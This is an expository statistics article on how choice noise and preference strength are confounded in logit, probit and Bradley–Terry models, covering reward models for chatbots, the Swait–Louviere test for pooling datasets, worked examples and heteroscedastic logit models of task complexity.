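# Choice Noise and the Scale of Utility: Comparing and Pooling Raters and Datasets

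## Why choices reveal only preference strength relative to noise

Choice data record which option a person picked from a set. For example, a transport planner might ask commuters to pick between two train tickets, or a company training a chatbot might pay people to mark the better of two answers to the same question. The data don't show how much better the chosen option was, so analysts estimate this with a statistical model, usually some form of the random utility model. In this model, a person picks the option with the highest sum of a systematic utility (how much the person values the option, given its recorded features) and a random term.

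If people always picked the option they valued most, they would make the same choices whether their preferences were strong or slight. We can infer the strength of a preference only because people sometimes pick the option they value less, and do so more often when the two are close in value. But they also do so more often when they choose carelessly. An inconsistent rater therefore looks like a rater with weaker preferences, which is a problem for anyone who compares or combines choices from different people, surveys or annotation projects.

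The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. Daniel McFadden, who won a Nobel prize for developing the theory and methods economists now use, credits Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce in a recollection for Access Magazine.

### The logit and probit formulas

The total utility of option a is U_a = u_a + ε_a, where u_a is the systematic utility and ε_a is the choice noise. The systematic utility is usually a sum of the option's attributes, such as fare and travel time, weighted by the person's taste weights w. Choice noise includes inattention and slips, but also "all the unobserved determinants of the utility" (Croissant 2020, *mlogit*). For example, a commuter may sensibly take the slow train because a friend rides it, but an analyst who has only fares and timetables must treat the friend's influence as noise.

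The person picks a over b when u_a + ε_a is larger than u_b + ε_b, or in other words when ε_b − ε_a is smaller than u_a − u_b. Turning that into a probability takes an assumption about how the noise varies. The logit model gives each option an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with variance π²/(6λ²). The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, and the probability comes out as

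P(a over b) = σ(λ(u_a − u_b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The factor λ is the scale parameter. The noise in each option's utility has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, so a larger λ means less noise. When λ is large, the person nearly always picks the option with the higher utility, even if the difference is small. When λ is close to zero, the choice is nearly random. The log odds of picking a over b are λ(u_a − u_b), which makes the logit easy to work with by hand. With more than two options, the probability of picking a is e^(λu_a) divided by the sum of e^(λu) over all the options.

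The name and symbol for λ vary across fields. Researchers in reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their behaviour, call it the rationality parameter and usually write it as β, which economists usually use for taste weights. Other papers use the temperature, which is 1/λ, so a higher temperature means noisier choices.

The probit model, which goes back to Thurstone, replaces the Gumbel draws with normal ones. If the noise on the two options has standard deviations s_a and s_b, then

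P(a over b) = Φ((u_a − u_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal noise s on both options the denominator is s√2, and 1/(s√2) plays the part of λ.

### Only the product of scale and utility can be estimated

Suppose a logit with utilities u and scale parameter λ describes somebody's choices perfectly. Now multiply every utility by some positive number c, so that the difference between a and b becomes c(u_a − u_b), and divide the scale parameter by c. The new log-odds are

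(λ/c) × c(u_a − u_b) = λ(u_a − u_b).

The c cancels for every pair and every size of choice set, because each utility enters the formula only as λu. A person with utilities of 1 and 3 and a λ of 2 has exactly the same choice probabilities as a person with utilities of 10 and 30 and a λ of 0.2, so observing more choices cannot help us distinguish them.

A person picks whichever option has the larger total, U_a or U_b. Multiplying both totals by ten multiplies the systematic part and the standard deviation of the noise by ten, but it does not change which total is larger. The original and rescaled descriptions therefore give the same choice on every draw of the noise, not just on average. This is true for any noise distribution.

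Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, counted the parameters that choices can identify and found that a two-option probit with fixed tastes has no free variance parameter. Probit users have sometimes missed this, perhaps because the variances appear explicitly in the formula. Bunch notes that experienced researchers had made the mistake in refereed journals, and names a study of travel mode choice that treated one variance as estimable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that choices also leave the overall scale undetermined in models that predict a separate mean and spread for each chatbot response. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. So does adding a constant to every mean, because the probabilities depend only on differences between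 means.

When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the analyst estimates λw, the scale parameter times each taste weight. Most software reports these products as "coefficients" and notes in the manual that λ has been set to 1. Croissant's package for the statistical language R does this because the overall scale of utility cannot be recovered. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, explain that setting the scale to 1 is another way of admitting that only the product is estimated. Because the value of 1 is assumed rather than measured, two datasets that both have λ set to 1 may differ in their true noise by a factor of five.

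An analyst can instead fix the size of the weights and estimate the temperature. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a user's choices between pairs of texts to infer how much the user cares about each of several qualities. They require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, so only one temperature fits the choices, provided the pairs vary enough to reveal every weight. They could not also have fixed the temperature at 1, because the way they scale the comparisons would then have limited the probability of preferring either text to at most 73%. The constraint treats every user as caring the same total amount about the qualities, so a user who cares little about any of them will appear to have strong views and a high temperature.

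Guessing the noise level is worse than normalizing it, because the guess is then treated as a known value. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies how to infer competing players' rewards from their moves. Earlier methods for this problem assumed that the temperature, or noise level, was known in advance. If the assumed value is wrong, the inferred rewards are systematically the wrong size, and more data will not correct the error.

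### Two raters with the same preferences

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, compare the same two answers, a and b, many times. Both value a above b by the same amount, 1. Ana picks a 90% of the time, so her odds are 9 to 1 and her log-odds are 2.20. Because the difference in value is 1, her λ is also 2.20. Ben's noise has twice the standard deviation of Ana's, so his λ is half of hers and his log-odds are 1.10. His odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so he picks a 75% of the time.

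An analyst who sets λ to 1 for both raters will report a utility difference of 2.20 for Ana and 1.10 for Ben, and may well conclude that Ben's preference is half as strong. That would be correct if Ben were as attentive as Ana and cared half as much.

| | Utility difference | λ | Log-odds | Picks a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Ben with twice the noise | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 75% |
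| Ben with half the preference | 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 75% |

We can't tell from other pairs of answers whether Ben is noisy or lukewarm, either. On a pair whose utilities lie 2 apart, Ana picks the better answer about 98.8% of the time (odds of 81) and the noisy Ben picks it 90% of the time. A lukewarm Ben, for whom the difference is 1, also picks it 90% of the time. Using a probit changes the numbers slightly (on a pair 1 apart, the noisy Ben picks the better answer 74% of the time instead of 75%), but the two Bens still make the same choices equally often.

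### Why asking again does not help

We could ask Ben the same question twice. We might expect a careless rater to contradict himself and a rater with a mild but real preference to give the same answer both times.

A Ben with a mild preference will not repeat his answers more consistently than a careless Ben. In the random utility model, each repetition brings fresh noise, which can easily overturn a mild preference. If a person picks a with probability p each time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% for Ana and 62.5% for either Ben, since p is 75% in both rows of the table. More repetitions would estimate p more precisely, but p depends only on the product of λ and the utility difference.

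People often contradict themselves when they repeat a choice. *Testing the Consistency of Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, an eye-tracking study, gave participants the same choice sets with the options in new positions, and they chose consistently only 69% of the time. With two options and independent noise, 69% agreement would mean picking the favourite about 81% of the time. That rate could reflect strong preferences with a lot of noise, or weak preferences with less noise. The new positions may also have swayed some participants, and the agreement rate cannot separate that effect from noise.

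Asking people the same question repeatedly can help separate lasting noise from momentary noise and measure their relative sizes. Some of what an analyst calls noise is stable, such as the influence of the commuter's friend, who rides the train every day. If people repeat their answers more often than a model based on the recorded attributes predicts, the analyst has probably left out stable influences. But repetition cannot show whether Ben has twice the momentary noise or half of everything else, because multiplying the momentary noise and everything else by c does not change any answer.

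Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes the same difficulty in terms of attention. A comparison may come out near 50–50 because the two answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to spot, such as when the other contains a subtle factual error in fluent prose. Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. Xing also derives how many labels it takes just to learn which answer is better when the signal is weak. This number grows in proportion to 1/(λ²Δ²), where Δ is the utility difference, so it also depends only on the product λΔ. Halving either λ or Δ quadruples the number of labels needed.

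### Bradley–Terry scores and reward models

Outside economics, the two-option logit is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score, and the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores. The model has no separate λ because the scores already include it. An option's score is its utility u multiplied by the rater's consistency λ, up to an added constant.

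This is the usual model behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train chatbots on people's judgements. They first train a reward model on comparisons to give each response a numerical score, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the standard assumption as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two courses of action. The formula shows no scale parameter because it follows the convention λ = 1, which is now so common that it no longer needs stating.

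A reward gap, the difference between the scores of two responses, is therefore a preference strength divided by a noise level. If three of every four labels favour a response, the fitted gap will be about 1.10, as for Ben. Labels from several annotators can also produce this gap if three quarters of the annotators firmly prefer that response and the rest just as firmly prefer the other. Fang and colleagues observe that the Bradley–Terry model can represent such disagreement only by shrinking the gap. The scores then look the same as they would if every annotator had found the two responses nearly equal.

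### Comparing models by their likelihood

Analysts judge how well a model fits by its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people actually made. The log-likelihood is zero if the model predicted every choice with certainty, and it becomes more negative as the fit gets worse. Fitting a logit or a reward model means finding the parameters that bring it as close to zero as possible (machine-learning papers flip the sign and call it a loss). The likelihood-ratio test checks whether a simpler version of a model is adequate by fitting both versions and doubling the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is true, the result follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as the simpler model has restrictions. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same pair 100 times, and Ana picks one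 option 90 times while Ben picks it 75 times. A model with one shared probability, 82.5%, has a log-likelihood of −92.7, while a model with a separate probability for each rater has −88.7. Twice the difference is 8.0, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84 for one restriction at the usual 5% level, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis that Ana and Ben have the same choice probability. Ben may choose more noisily than Ana or have a weaker preference, but the test can't distinguish these explanations because both give identical probabilities to every choice and therefore identical log-likelihoods.

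The algebra behind this was in textbooks by 1985, but researchers were slower to recognize its consequence for comparisons. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere drew attention to this consequence among people who model consumer and travel choices, and gave a procedure for testing whether two datasets differ in tastes or only in noise. In sociology, Allison (1999) warned in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* that the pitfall had "largely gone unnoticed", and illustrated it with the promotions of male and female biochemists.

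Experience with ordinary linear regression may have led people to overlook how noise affects coefficients in choice models. In linear regression, the outcome has units, such as dollars of salary, and extra noise makes a coefficient less precise but not smaller on average. A choice has no units, so extra noise shrinks the coefficients. Allison compares logit and probit coefficients to standardized coefficients, which analysts already knew not to compare across groups whose spread differs. Logit and probit coefficients are always standardized, and there is no unstandardized version to use instead. Allison also shows that if a probit model omits an influence that is unrelated to the recorded attributes but varies as much as the rest of the noise, every coefficient shrinks to about 71% of what it was.

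### What the confound leaves intact

A good deal survives, because λ is positive and multiplies everything alike.

The noise level does not affect a coefficient's sign. If Ana's coefficient for length is positive and Ben's is negative, noise cannot be the reason, as Allison points out, so the two differ in taste. A true coefficient of zero also stays zero at any noise level, so the usual test of whether an attribute matters remains valid within each group.

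Noise also leaves ratios of taste weights unchanged, because λ cancels. In Croissant's example, a traveller has a coefficient of 1.5 for an hour of travel time and 0.05 for a dollar of cost. The ratio is 30, so the traveller would pay up to $30 to save an hour. If the noise doubles, the coefficients fall to 0.75 and 0.025, but the hour is still worth $30. Economists who need to compare people therefore often compare willingness to pay. Ratios of utility differences don't depend on noise either, so the analyst can say that Ben prefers a to b twice as strongly as he prefers c to d.

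A single rater's choices also reveal the order of the options' values, provided the rater's noise is about the same from one comparison to the next. Xing constructs a case where the noise varies. Three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and in every pair most picks go to the better answer, but the difference between the middle and bottom answers is much easier to see than the others. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices ranks the middle answer first. If the noise can vary freely from pair to pair, the choices reveal only which option in each pair has the higher value, because any set of values that agrees with the majorities will fit the data perfectly, given suitable noise levels.

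The sizes of coefficients and reward gaps estimated from choices alone cannot be compared across raters or datasets. A coefficient of 2.20 for Ana and 1.10 for Ben does not show that Ana cares more. Likewise, a reward gap of 3 in one annotation project and 1 in another does not show that the first project's annotators saw a bigger difference in quality. Such claims need something besides the choices, such as an assumption that the two raters share a taste, or a measurement in units common to both, such as money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses money in this way. Each person's choices at first yield only the product of that person's rationality parameter and tastes. Further choices with known payments attached then separate the two, assuming that an extra unit of money adds the same utility for everyone.

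## Testing whether two choice datasets differ in preferences or in noise

We can sometimes estimate the ratio of two datasets' scale parameters, even though we can't estimate either parameter alone. If two groups of raters have the same taste weights but one group is noisier, the noisier group's coefficients are a scaled-down copy of the other group's. If the groups have different tastes, some coefficients will usually shrink more than others, or change sign. Swait and Louviere's procedure tests whether one set of coefficients is a rescaled copy of the other and, if so, whether the rescaling factor differs from 1.

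A group that cares half as much about everything, like Ben, also produces a scaled-down copy of the other group's coefficients, so the test can't distinguish its tastes from the other group's. In this test, "equal tastes" therefore means only that both groups would trade one attribute for another at the same rate.

### The procedure

Suppose both datasets describe their options by the same K attributes. The coefficients are λ₁w₁ in dataset 1 and λ₂w₂ in dataset 2. If the taste weights w₁ and w₂ are equal, the coefficients in dataset 2 equal those in dataset 1 multiplied by the relative scale s = λ₂/λ₁.

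1. Fit a logit to each dataset alone. This takes K coefficients per dataset, or 2K in all, and gives the log-likelihoods L₁ and L₂.
2. Fit the two datasets together with one list of K coefficients, multiplied by s in dataset 2, and estimate s as well. This takes K + 1 parameters and gives the log-likelihood L_s.
3. Test taste equality with T_taste = 2[(L₁ + L₂) − L_s]. The common list has 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 fewer parameters than the separate fits, so the statistic has K − 1 degrees of freedom. If it exceeds the chi-square threshold, conclude that tastes differ and stop.
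4. If it does not, fit the datasets together again with s set to 1, which takes K parameters and gives L_p. Test scale equality with T_scale = 2(L_s − L_p), which has (K + 1) − K = 1 degree of freedom.

Louviere and Swait, who devised the test, also gave the taste test K − 1 degrees of freedom in a later paper with David Hensher, *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (1999). The two statistics add up to 2[(L₁ + L₂) − L_p], which has K degrees of freedom and tests whether the datasets have identical coefficients. A significant total doesn't show whether the datasets differ in preferences, noise or both, so the analyst needs the two separate statistics.

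The taste test comes first because the relative scale, s, has a clear meaning only if tastes match. When they don't, no single factor converts one dataset's coefficients into the other's, and the estimate of s is a compromise between the different factors that would fit each attribute. Testing whether that estimate differs from 1 then has no useful interpretation.

Analysts can estimate s by a grid search. They pick a trial value such as 0.5, multiply every attribute in dataset 2 by it (which has the same effect as multiplying the coefficients by it), fit an ordinary logit to the combined data and note the log-likelihood. They repeat this over a range of values and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood. Treating that value as known makes the coefficients look more precise than they are. A heteroscedastic logit, which lets the scale parameter vary, instead estimates s directly along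 with the coefficients and gives a standard error for s. With either method, s counts as an estimated parameter.

With only one coefficient, the taste test has no degrees of freedom, because any positive number is a multiple of any other. So we can't tell from Ana's and Ben's choices between a single pair of answers whether their tastes match. If raters compare n answers and the analyst fits a Bradley–Terry score for each, only n − 1 of the scores are free. The taste test then has n − 2 degrees of freedom, so it needs at least three answers.

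Many choice models also include a constant for each named option, such as the train, to capture appeal that the recorded attributes don't explain. Hensher and colleagues leave these constants out of the taste comparison. The constants reflect unrecorded factors, which may differ between datasets even if people value the recorded attributes identically. If each dataset keeps its own constants in every fit, they add the same number of parameters each time, so the degrees of freedom stay the same.

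The datasets don't have to use the same kind of question. Hensher and colleagues explain how to turn a ranking of N options into N − 1 choices: the top option beats all the others, the second beats all below it, and so on. An annotation project that collected rankings can therefore be compared with one that collected pairwise choices.

### Plotting one set of coefficients against the other

A plot can show where two datasets differ. Each attribute is a point, with its coefficient in dataset 1 on the horizontal axis and its coefficient in dataset 2 on the vertical axis. If tastes match, the points lie on a straight line through the origin whose slope is the relative scale. With three or more datasets, the analyst can plot each one against the same reference dataset, and again, if tastes match, each should form a line through the origin.

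A point far from the line marks an attribute that the two groups may value differently. If the point lies in the upper left or lower right of the plot, the attribute's coefficient has opposite signs in the two datasets. The analyst can give that attribute a separate coefficient in each dataset and test whether the rest still match, although choosing the exception after looking at the data makes the test easier to pass.

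Hensher and colleagues call the plot a diagnostic aid, not a test, because it ignores sampling error. An imprecise coefficient may fall far from the line or close to it by chance. Units also affect the plot's appearance. Measuring a fare in cents instead of dollars divides both its coefficients by 100. This doesn't move the point on or off the line, but it does move it towards the origin, where a real disagreement can be hard to see.

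### How groups with different tastes can pass

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, give two examples in which groups with different preferences pass the taste test. One uses simulated people, so the true weights are known. The other uses a survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife.

| | Simulated groups | Wildlife survey |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, group A alone | −5441.26 | −1305.79 |
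| Log-likelihood, group B alone | −5487.79 | −428.68 |
| Sum of the separate fits | −10929.05 | −1734.47 |
| Common tastes, free relative scale | −10929.05 | −1738.65 |
| Common tastes, equal scale | −10941.14 | −1838.98 |
| Taste statistic (degrees of freedom) | 0.02 (3) | 8.34 (4) |
| p-value for equal tastes | 0.9995 | 0.08 |
| Estimated relative scale of B | 0.32 | 0.00000002 |

In the simulation, 5,000 people in each group made one choice each among three options with four attributes. Group A's true weights were 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. Group B's were 0, 0, 1 and −1, so its members did not care about the first two attributes. The standard deviation of group B's noise was about 1.8 times that of group A's.

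The model with common tastes and a free relative scale fits almost exactly as well as the two separate models. Davis and colleagues report a taste statistic of 0.02, far below the 7.81 needed to reject equal tastes. Requiring equal scales as well lowers the log-likelihood by 12.09, which gives a scale statistic of about 24.2, well above the threshold of 3.84. An analyst would conclude that the groups have the same tastes and that B is noisier.

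The conclusion about tastes is wrong, and the estimated relative scale is misleading. B's true scale parameter is 0.56 times A's (4.5/8), but the estimate is 0.32. The estimate is too low because B also cares half as much as A about the last two attributes, and the test counts this difference in taste as noise. Halving 0.56 gives 0.28, close to the estimate.

The taste test failed here because B's data contain little information about preferences. B's fitted coefficient on the first attribute was 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.06, so plausible values run from roughly −0.09 to 0.15. If B shared A's tastes, the coefficient would be A's 0.12 multiplied by 0.32, or 0.04. The range includes both 0.04 and the true value, zero, and the estimate happened to fall near 0.04. All four of B's estimates are between a quarter and a third of A's, so the points on the plot would lie nearly on a straight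 line.

The choices were so noisy that even 5,000 per group gave the test little power. A rough calculation, which assumes the four attributes varied equally and independently, suggests that the test would reject equal tastes in only about 8% of such samples, compared with the 5% expected if tastes were equal. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take about 25 times as many choices. A p-value of 0.9995 is therefore almost no evidence that the groups have the same tastes.

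### Why a very noisy group can pass against anyone

The wildlife survey asked people to choose among packages that differed in location, the bird species they protected and how much of the compensation was direct. After the survey, Davis and colleagues picked out 68 respondents who seemed to have chosen at random and tested whether they had the same tastes as the other 250.

The 250 had strong views. For example, their coefficient for a project in Queensland instead of Western Australia was −2.51. For the 68 it was 0.35, and their coefficients taken together did not differ significantly from zero. Yet the taste test does not reject equal tastes, since its statistic of 8.34 is below the threshold of 9.49. The estimated relative scale is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which shrinks all the common weights to almost zero for the 68, so the test cannot distinguish having the same tastes as everyone else from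 having none.

The test of identical coefficients, which doesn't allow a free relative scale, strongly rejects equality, with a statistic of 209. The paper lists four degrees of freedom for this test, but the correct number is five because the model has five coefficients. The printed threshold, 11.07, is already the one for five degrees of freedom, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

The taste test could not have rejected equal tastes for the 68 respondents in group B, even if the 250 in group A had exactly the opposite preferences. When we fit the groups together, we can always give A its own best coefficients and shrink B's relative scale towards zero, which amounts to predicting that B guesses. The log-likelihood lost by assuming common tastes is therefore at most what B's own coefficients gain over guessing. For these 68 respondents, twice that gain is 8.34, so the taste statistic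 could not have reached the 9.49 needed to reject, whatever group A preferred.

The taste statistic equals this ceiling because the two groups' coefficients mostly have opposite signs. The best-fitting multiple would be negative, but a scale parameter has to be positive, so the estimate goes as close to zero as the software allows. The usual chi-square threshold also isn't quite right at such a boundary.

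The ceiling is easy to check, since most software reports how much a fitted model improves on guessing. For group B in the simulation, the ceiling was 10.54 and the threshold was 7.81, so rejecting equal tastes would have taken most of the evidence in B's choices. If either dataset's ceiling is below the threshold, the test cannot reject equal tastes, so a pass is uninformative. A ceiling above the threshold does not guarantee good power. To estimate power, the analyst can simulate choices from groups whose tastes differ by an amount that would matter, at the noise levels found in the data, and count how often the test rejects.

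In another of Davis and colleagues' examples, 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile saw sets of reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds and picked the most and least important reason in each set. The test had a better chance of detecting a difference in tastes here, because the ceiling for the "least important" picks was 26.0 and the threshold was 11.07. The taste statistic was 6.39 (p = 0.27), and the relative scale for the "least important" picks was 0.37. This is better evidence that the fishers applied the same values to both questions, but less consistently when choosing the least important reason. However, one reason had a coefficient of 0.69 in the "most important" picks and −0.16 in the "least important" picks, so it would be worth examining before pooling the two sets of picks.

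### A demonstration with simulated patients

*Taste or Scale?* (Medical Decision Making, June 2026) applies the procedure to 500 simulated patients and 500 simulated caregivers. Each chose three times among two cancer treatments and no treatment. The treatments varied in added months of life, survival rate, side effects and cost. The test for a difference in taste was not significant (statistic 7.87, p > 0.10), but the test for a difference in scale was (statistic 134.1, p < 0.001), so the procedure attributed the difference between the groups to noise.

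This was the correct answer, because the simulation gave patients and caregivers the same tastes and different scale parameters. The example shows analysts how to carry out the procedure and read its results, and the paper describes its findings as illustrative. The example can't show that the procedure works, because a test that never rejected equal tastes would also have reached the correct conclusion about these two groups' tastes.

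To validate the taste test, a researcher would need many simulated pairs of datasets, because a single dataset with equal tastes can't show how often the test rejects. In some pairs, the groups would have equal tastes, and the test should reject about 5% of the time. In others, tastes would differ by known amounts, and the test should reject often enough to be useful. The second set matters more to anyone who pools data when the test doesn't reject, and the simulation by Davis and colleagues shows how badly the test can perform on such pairs.

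### Joining survey choices to market choices

Researchers wanted relative scales partly so that they could combine surveys with records of what people bought or how they travelled. A survey can vary price and travel time independently, and can include a train line that doesn't exist yet. Records show what people do when they have to pay, but in real markets the attributes often move together and vary little. The two sources are also unlikely to be equally noisy, so combining them requires a scale parameter. Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2016), who use market data as a "reality check" on survey estimates, trace this insight to Ben-Akiva and Morikawa in 1990 and to Swait and Louviere in 1993.

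Morikawa, for example, combined actual choices between rail and car for trips between Dutch cities with survey answers about how strongly people preferred one or the other. Hensher and colleagues report that the coefficients passed the test of proportionality and that the survey's scale parameter was 0.27 times that for the real trips. This ratio means that the standard deviation of the survey's error was nearly four times as large and the variance about 14 times as large, although Hensher and colleagues describe the variance as about four times as large.

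Hensher and Louviere (1998) combined survey choices and observed choices by commuters in six Australian cities. The survey included two forms of transport that the commuters couldn't yet use, light rail and buses on dedicated roads. They set the scale of the observed choices to 1 and estimated a separate scale for each form of transport in the survey. These estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.56, so the noise in the survey choices had roughly twice the standard deviation of the noise in the observed choices.

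The same study shows why researchers want to borrow information from surveys. The observed choices alone gave a coefficient of −0.010 for a minute on public transport, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The survey's coefficient was −0.075, with a standard error about a sixth of its size. The cost coefficients were much closer, at −0.47 and −0.55. On a plot, these points would not lie on one line, but the observed travel-time coefficient is so uncertain that the plot can't show whether tastes differed. If the analyst imposes common tastes, the survey will largely determine the value of travel time, and the result will depend on an assumption that the observed choices can barely test.

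A single relative scale also assumes that noise is equally large for every option within a dataset. When Hensher and Louviere let noise vary between forms of transport within each source, their estimates of how people respond to prices changed. A 1% rise in fuel costs reduced the chance of driving alone by about 0.75% in the survey-only logit and by 0.47% in the joint model with separate noise levels. Swait and Louviere's procedure assumes noise differs only between datasets, so it would not detect differences in noise between options. Researchers can also let the scale parameter depend on features of the choice task.

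By 1999, according to Hensher and colleagues, researchers had run more than a dozen tests of whether different sources of choice data have proportional coefficients, with few serious rejections. The sources included surveys and real choices about freight shipping, holiday trips and where to hunt moose. Hensher and colleagues argue that researchers who report that preferences vary with the context or question format should now have to show that unequal noise can't explain their results. This is reasonable, since noise is a simpler explanation and many earlier studies hadn't considered it. But the tests support common tastes less strongly than their number suggests, because a test that finds no difference is evidence only to the extent that it could have detected one, and survey data are often noisy enough to make that doubtful.

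### How researchers use the test, and how often

Researchers often use the procedure to decide which responses they can analyse together. McDermott, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding general practitioner and pharmacist preferences for pharmacogenetic testing in primary care*, asked 121 general practitioners and 114 pharmacists in the UK to choose between services that test a patient's genes before prescribing. They randomly assigned each respondent to consider a patient with either joint pain or low mood. Using the procedure, they found no difference in tastes or noise between the two scenarios, so they pooled the responses across scenarios. They did find differences between the professions, so they analysed general practitioners and pharmacists separately.

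A difference in noise alone would poorly explain the gap between the professions in McDermott and colleagues' results. The pharmacists' coefficient for receiving results on a small panel of genes was less than half the doctors' (0.24 against 0.56), but their coefficient for each day of waiting was larger in size (−0.10 against −0.07). A difference in noise would multiply every coefficient by the same factor, so it couldn't shrink one and enlarge another, although sampling error may account for part of the pattern. McDermott and colleagues say that the professions differ in scale as well as tastes, but their procedure can't establish this, because it gives no meaningful relative scale when tastes differ. They pooled the two scenarios because they found no difference between them among fewer than 250 people. An estimate of the test's power would make that decision more convincing.

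Most studies don't check for unequal noise. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments on what patients, clinicians and the public want from medical AI. Twenty examined whether preferences varied between people, but only one analysed differences in scale. The studies were otherwise well documented, reporting an average of 84% of the items on a standard checklist. Zhang and colleagues warn that some of the variation these studies attribute to preferences may be noise, especially since people may find it hard to judge AI features they can't observe.

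### What to report

The same fitted model can appear to support different conclusions depending on which group has its scale set to 1. In the simulation by Davis and colleagues, setting group A's scale to 1 makes all four attributes statistically significant. A reader would conclude that everyone cares about all four and that group B is less consistent. Setting B's scale to 1 instead shrinks the coefficients on the first two attributes from 0.12 and −0.12 to 0.04 and −0.04, and they are no longer significant. The log-likelihood is −10929.05 either way. Only the second version gives readers a hint that B may not care about the first two attributes.

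Significance changes because B's coefficients are the common coefficients multiplied by an estimated relative scale. If we knew the relative scale exactly, the coefficients and their standard errors would shrink by the same factor and significance would stay the same. Since we have to estimate it, its uncertainty adds to the uncertainty in the common coefficients. Davis and colleagues illustrate this with two more simulated datasets, in which the noisier group's relative scale was almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.21. All four attributes remained significant for the noisier group in the dataset with the more precise estimate of relative scale, and none remained significant in the other.

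This problem doesn't affect every study. When Davis and colleagues rescaled the results of three published studies with fairly precise relative scales, the interpretation barely changed. But of 15 papers they reviewed that sorted respondents into more and less consistent classes, none discussed how rescaling the coefficients for the other class might change its conclusions, and some didn't report the relative scale. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, a later paper by Davis, Burton and Kragt, again found published work that misread coefficients this way.

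A report of the test should therefore give the relative scale with its standard error or confidence interval, and identify the group whose scale is set to 1. It should list the coefficients and standard errors rescaled for every group, next to those from the separate fits, so readers can see whether an attribute that matters to one group has any clear effect on the other's choices. It should also include all the log-likelihoods and parameter counts, so readers can recompute both statistics and catch mistakes in the degrees of freedom. If the log-likelihood for pure guessing is also given, they can check whether the noisier group could have failed the taste test.

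## Measuring how task complexity, fatigue and learning change choice noise

The two-dataset test gives one ratio between two levels of noise. To find out what makes people choose more or less consistently, researchers let the scale parameter vary from choice to choice with recorded features of the task or the person. These might be the number of options, how many questions the person has already answered, or the person's age. The usual model is the heteroscedastic logit, in which

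λ = exp(γ′z) = exp(γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Here z lists the features and γ lists their effects on consistency. The analyst estimates γ together with the taste weights. The exponential keeps λ positive. λ has to equal 1 for some set of feature values, and leaving the constant out of the formula makes it equal 1 when every feature is zero.

Raising a feature by one unit multiplies λ by e^γ and the standard deviation of the noise by e^(−γ). Suppose z counts the questions Ana has already answered, and γ is −0.05. After ten questions, her λ is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 times its starting value. Suppose also that she picked the better answer in some pair 90% of the time at the start, which is a log-odds of 2.20. Her log-odds are now 1.33, so she picks it 79% of the time. Some papers model the size of the noise instead of λ, which reverses the sign of every γ, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

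γ is easiest to interpret when the researcher assigns the feature at random. The same people, with the same tastes, then answer both the easy and the hard questions. Comparisons between people lack this protection. Feit (2009), in *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, analysed a survey about personal computers and found that older respondents chose less consistently, while people who considered themselves experts chose more consistently. But experts may also care more about the differences between computers, which would raise their fitted λ just as careful choosing would.

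The same problem affects advice based on such models. In *Understanding Preference Heterogeneity in Digital Neurorehabilitation*, Fischer, Sadler and colleagues ran a choice experiment on digital rehabilitation after a stroke and used a heteroscedastic logit to study how consistently the 1,055 respondents chose. They suggest that people who decide inconsistently may need clearer guidance. This would help those who were confused by the options, but not those who understood them and had only mild preferences.

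### Entropy as a measure of complexity

A choice can be hard because it has many options, because each option has many attributes, or because the options are about equally good. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, summarize all this in one number, the entropy of the choice set. They first work out the probability Q_j that a logit with λ = 1 gives to each option, and then compute

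H = −Σ Q_j ln Q_j.

Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen. With two options, it is 0.33 if the choice probabilities are 90% and 10%, 0.56 if they are 75% and 25%, and 0.69 if they are equal. With J equally attractive options it is ln J, so three such options give 1.10 and six give 1.79.

Swait and Adamowicz then set λ = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²) and predict that noise will first rise with entropy and then fall, which requires θ₁ to be negative and θ₂ to be positive. They assume that people have limited mental effort. When one option is clearly best, people find it easily and choose consistently. In harder sets, some people work out the trade-offs and others don't, which makes the choices noisier. When the options are worth nearly the same, people also value them nearly the same, so Swait and Adamowicz expect the noise to shrink again.

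A logit with constant λ already predicts that people will split evenly between two equally good options, so the θs measure whether choices in close sets are more or less random than that model predicts.

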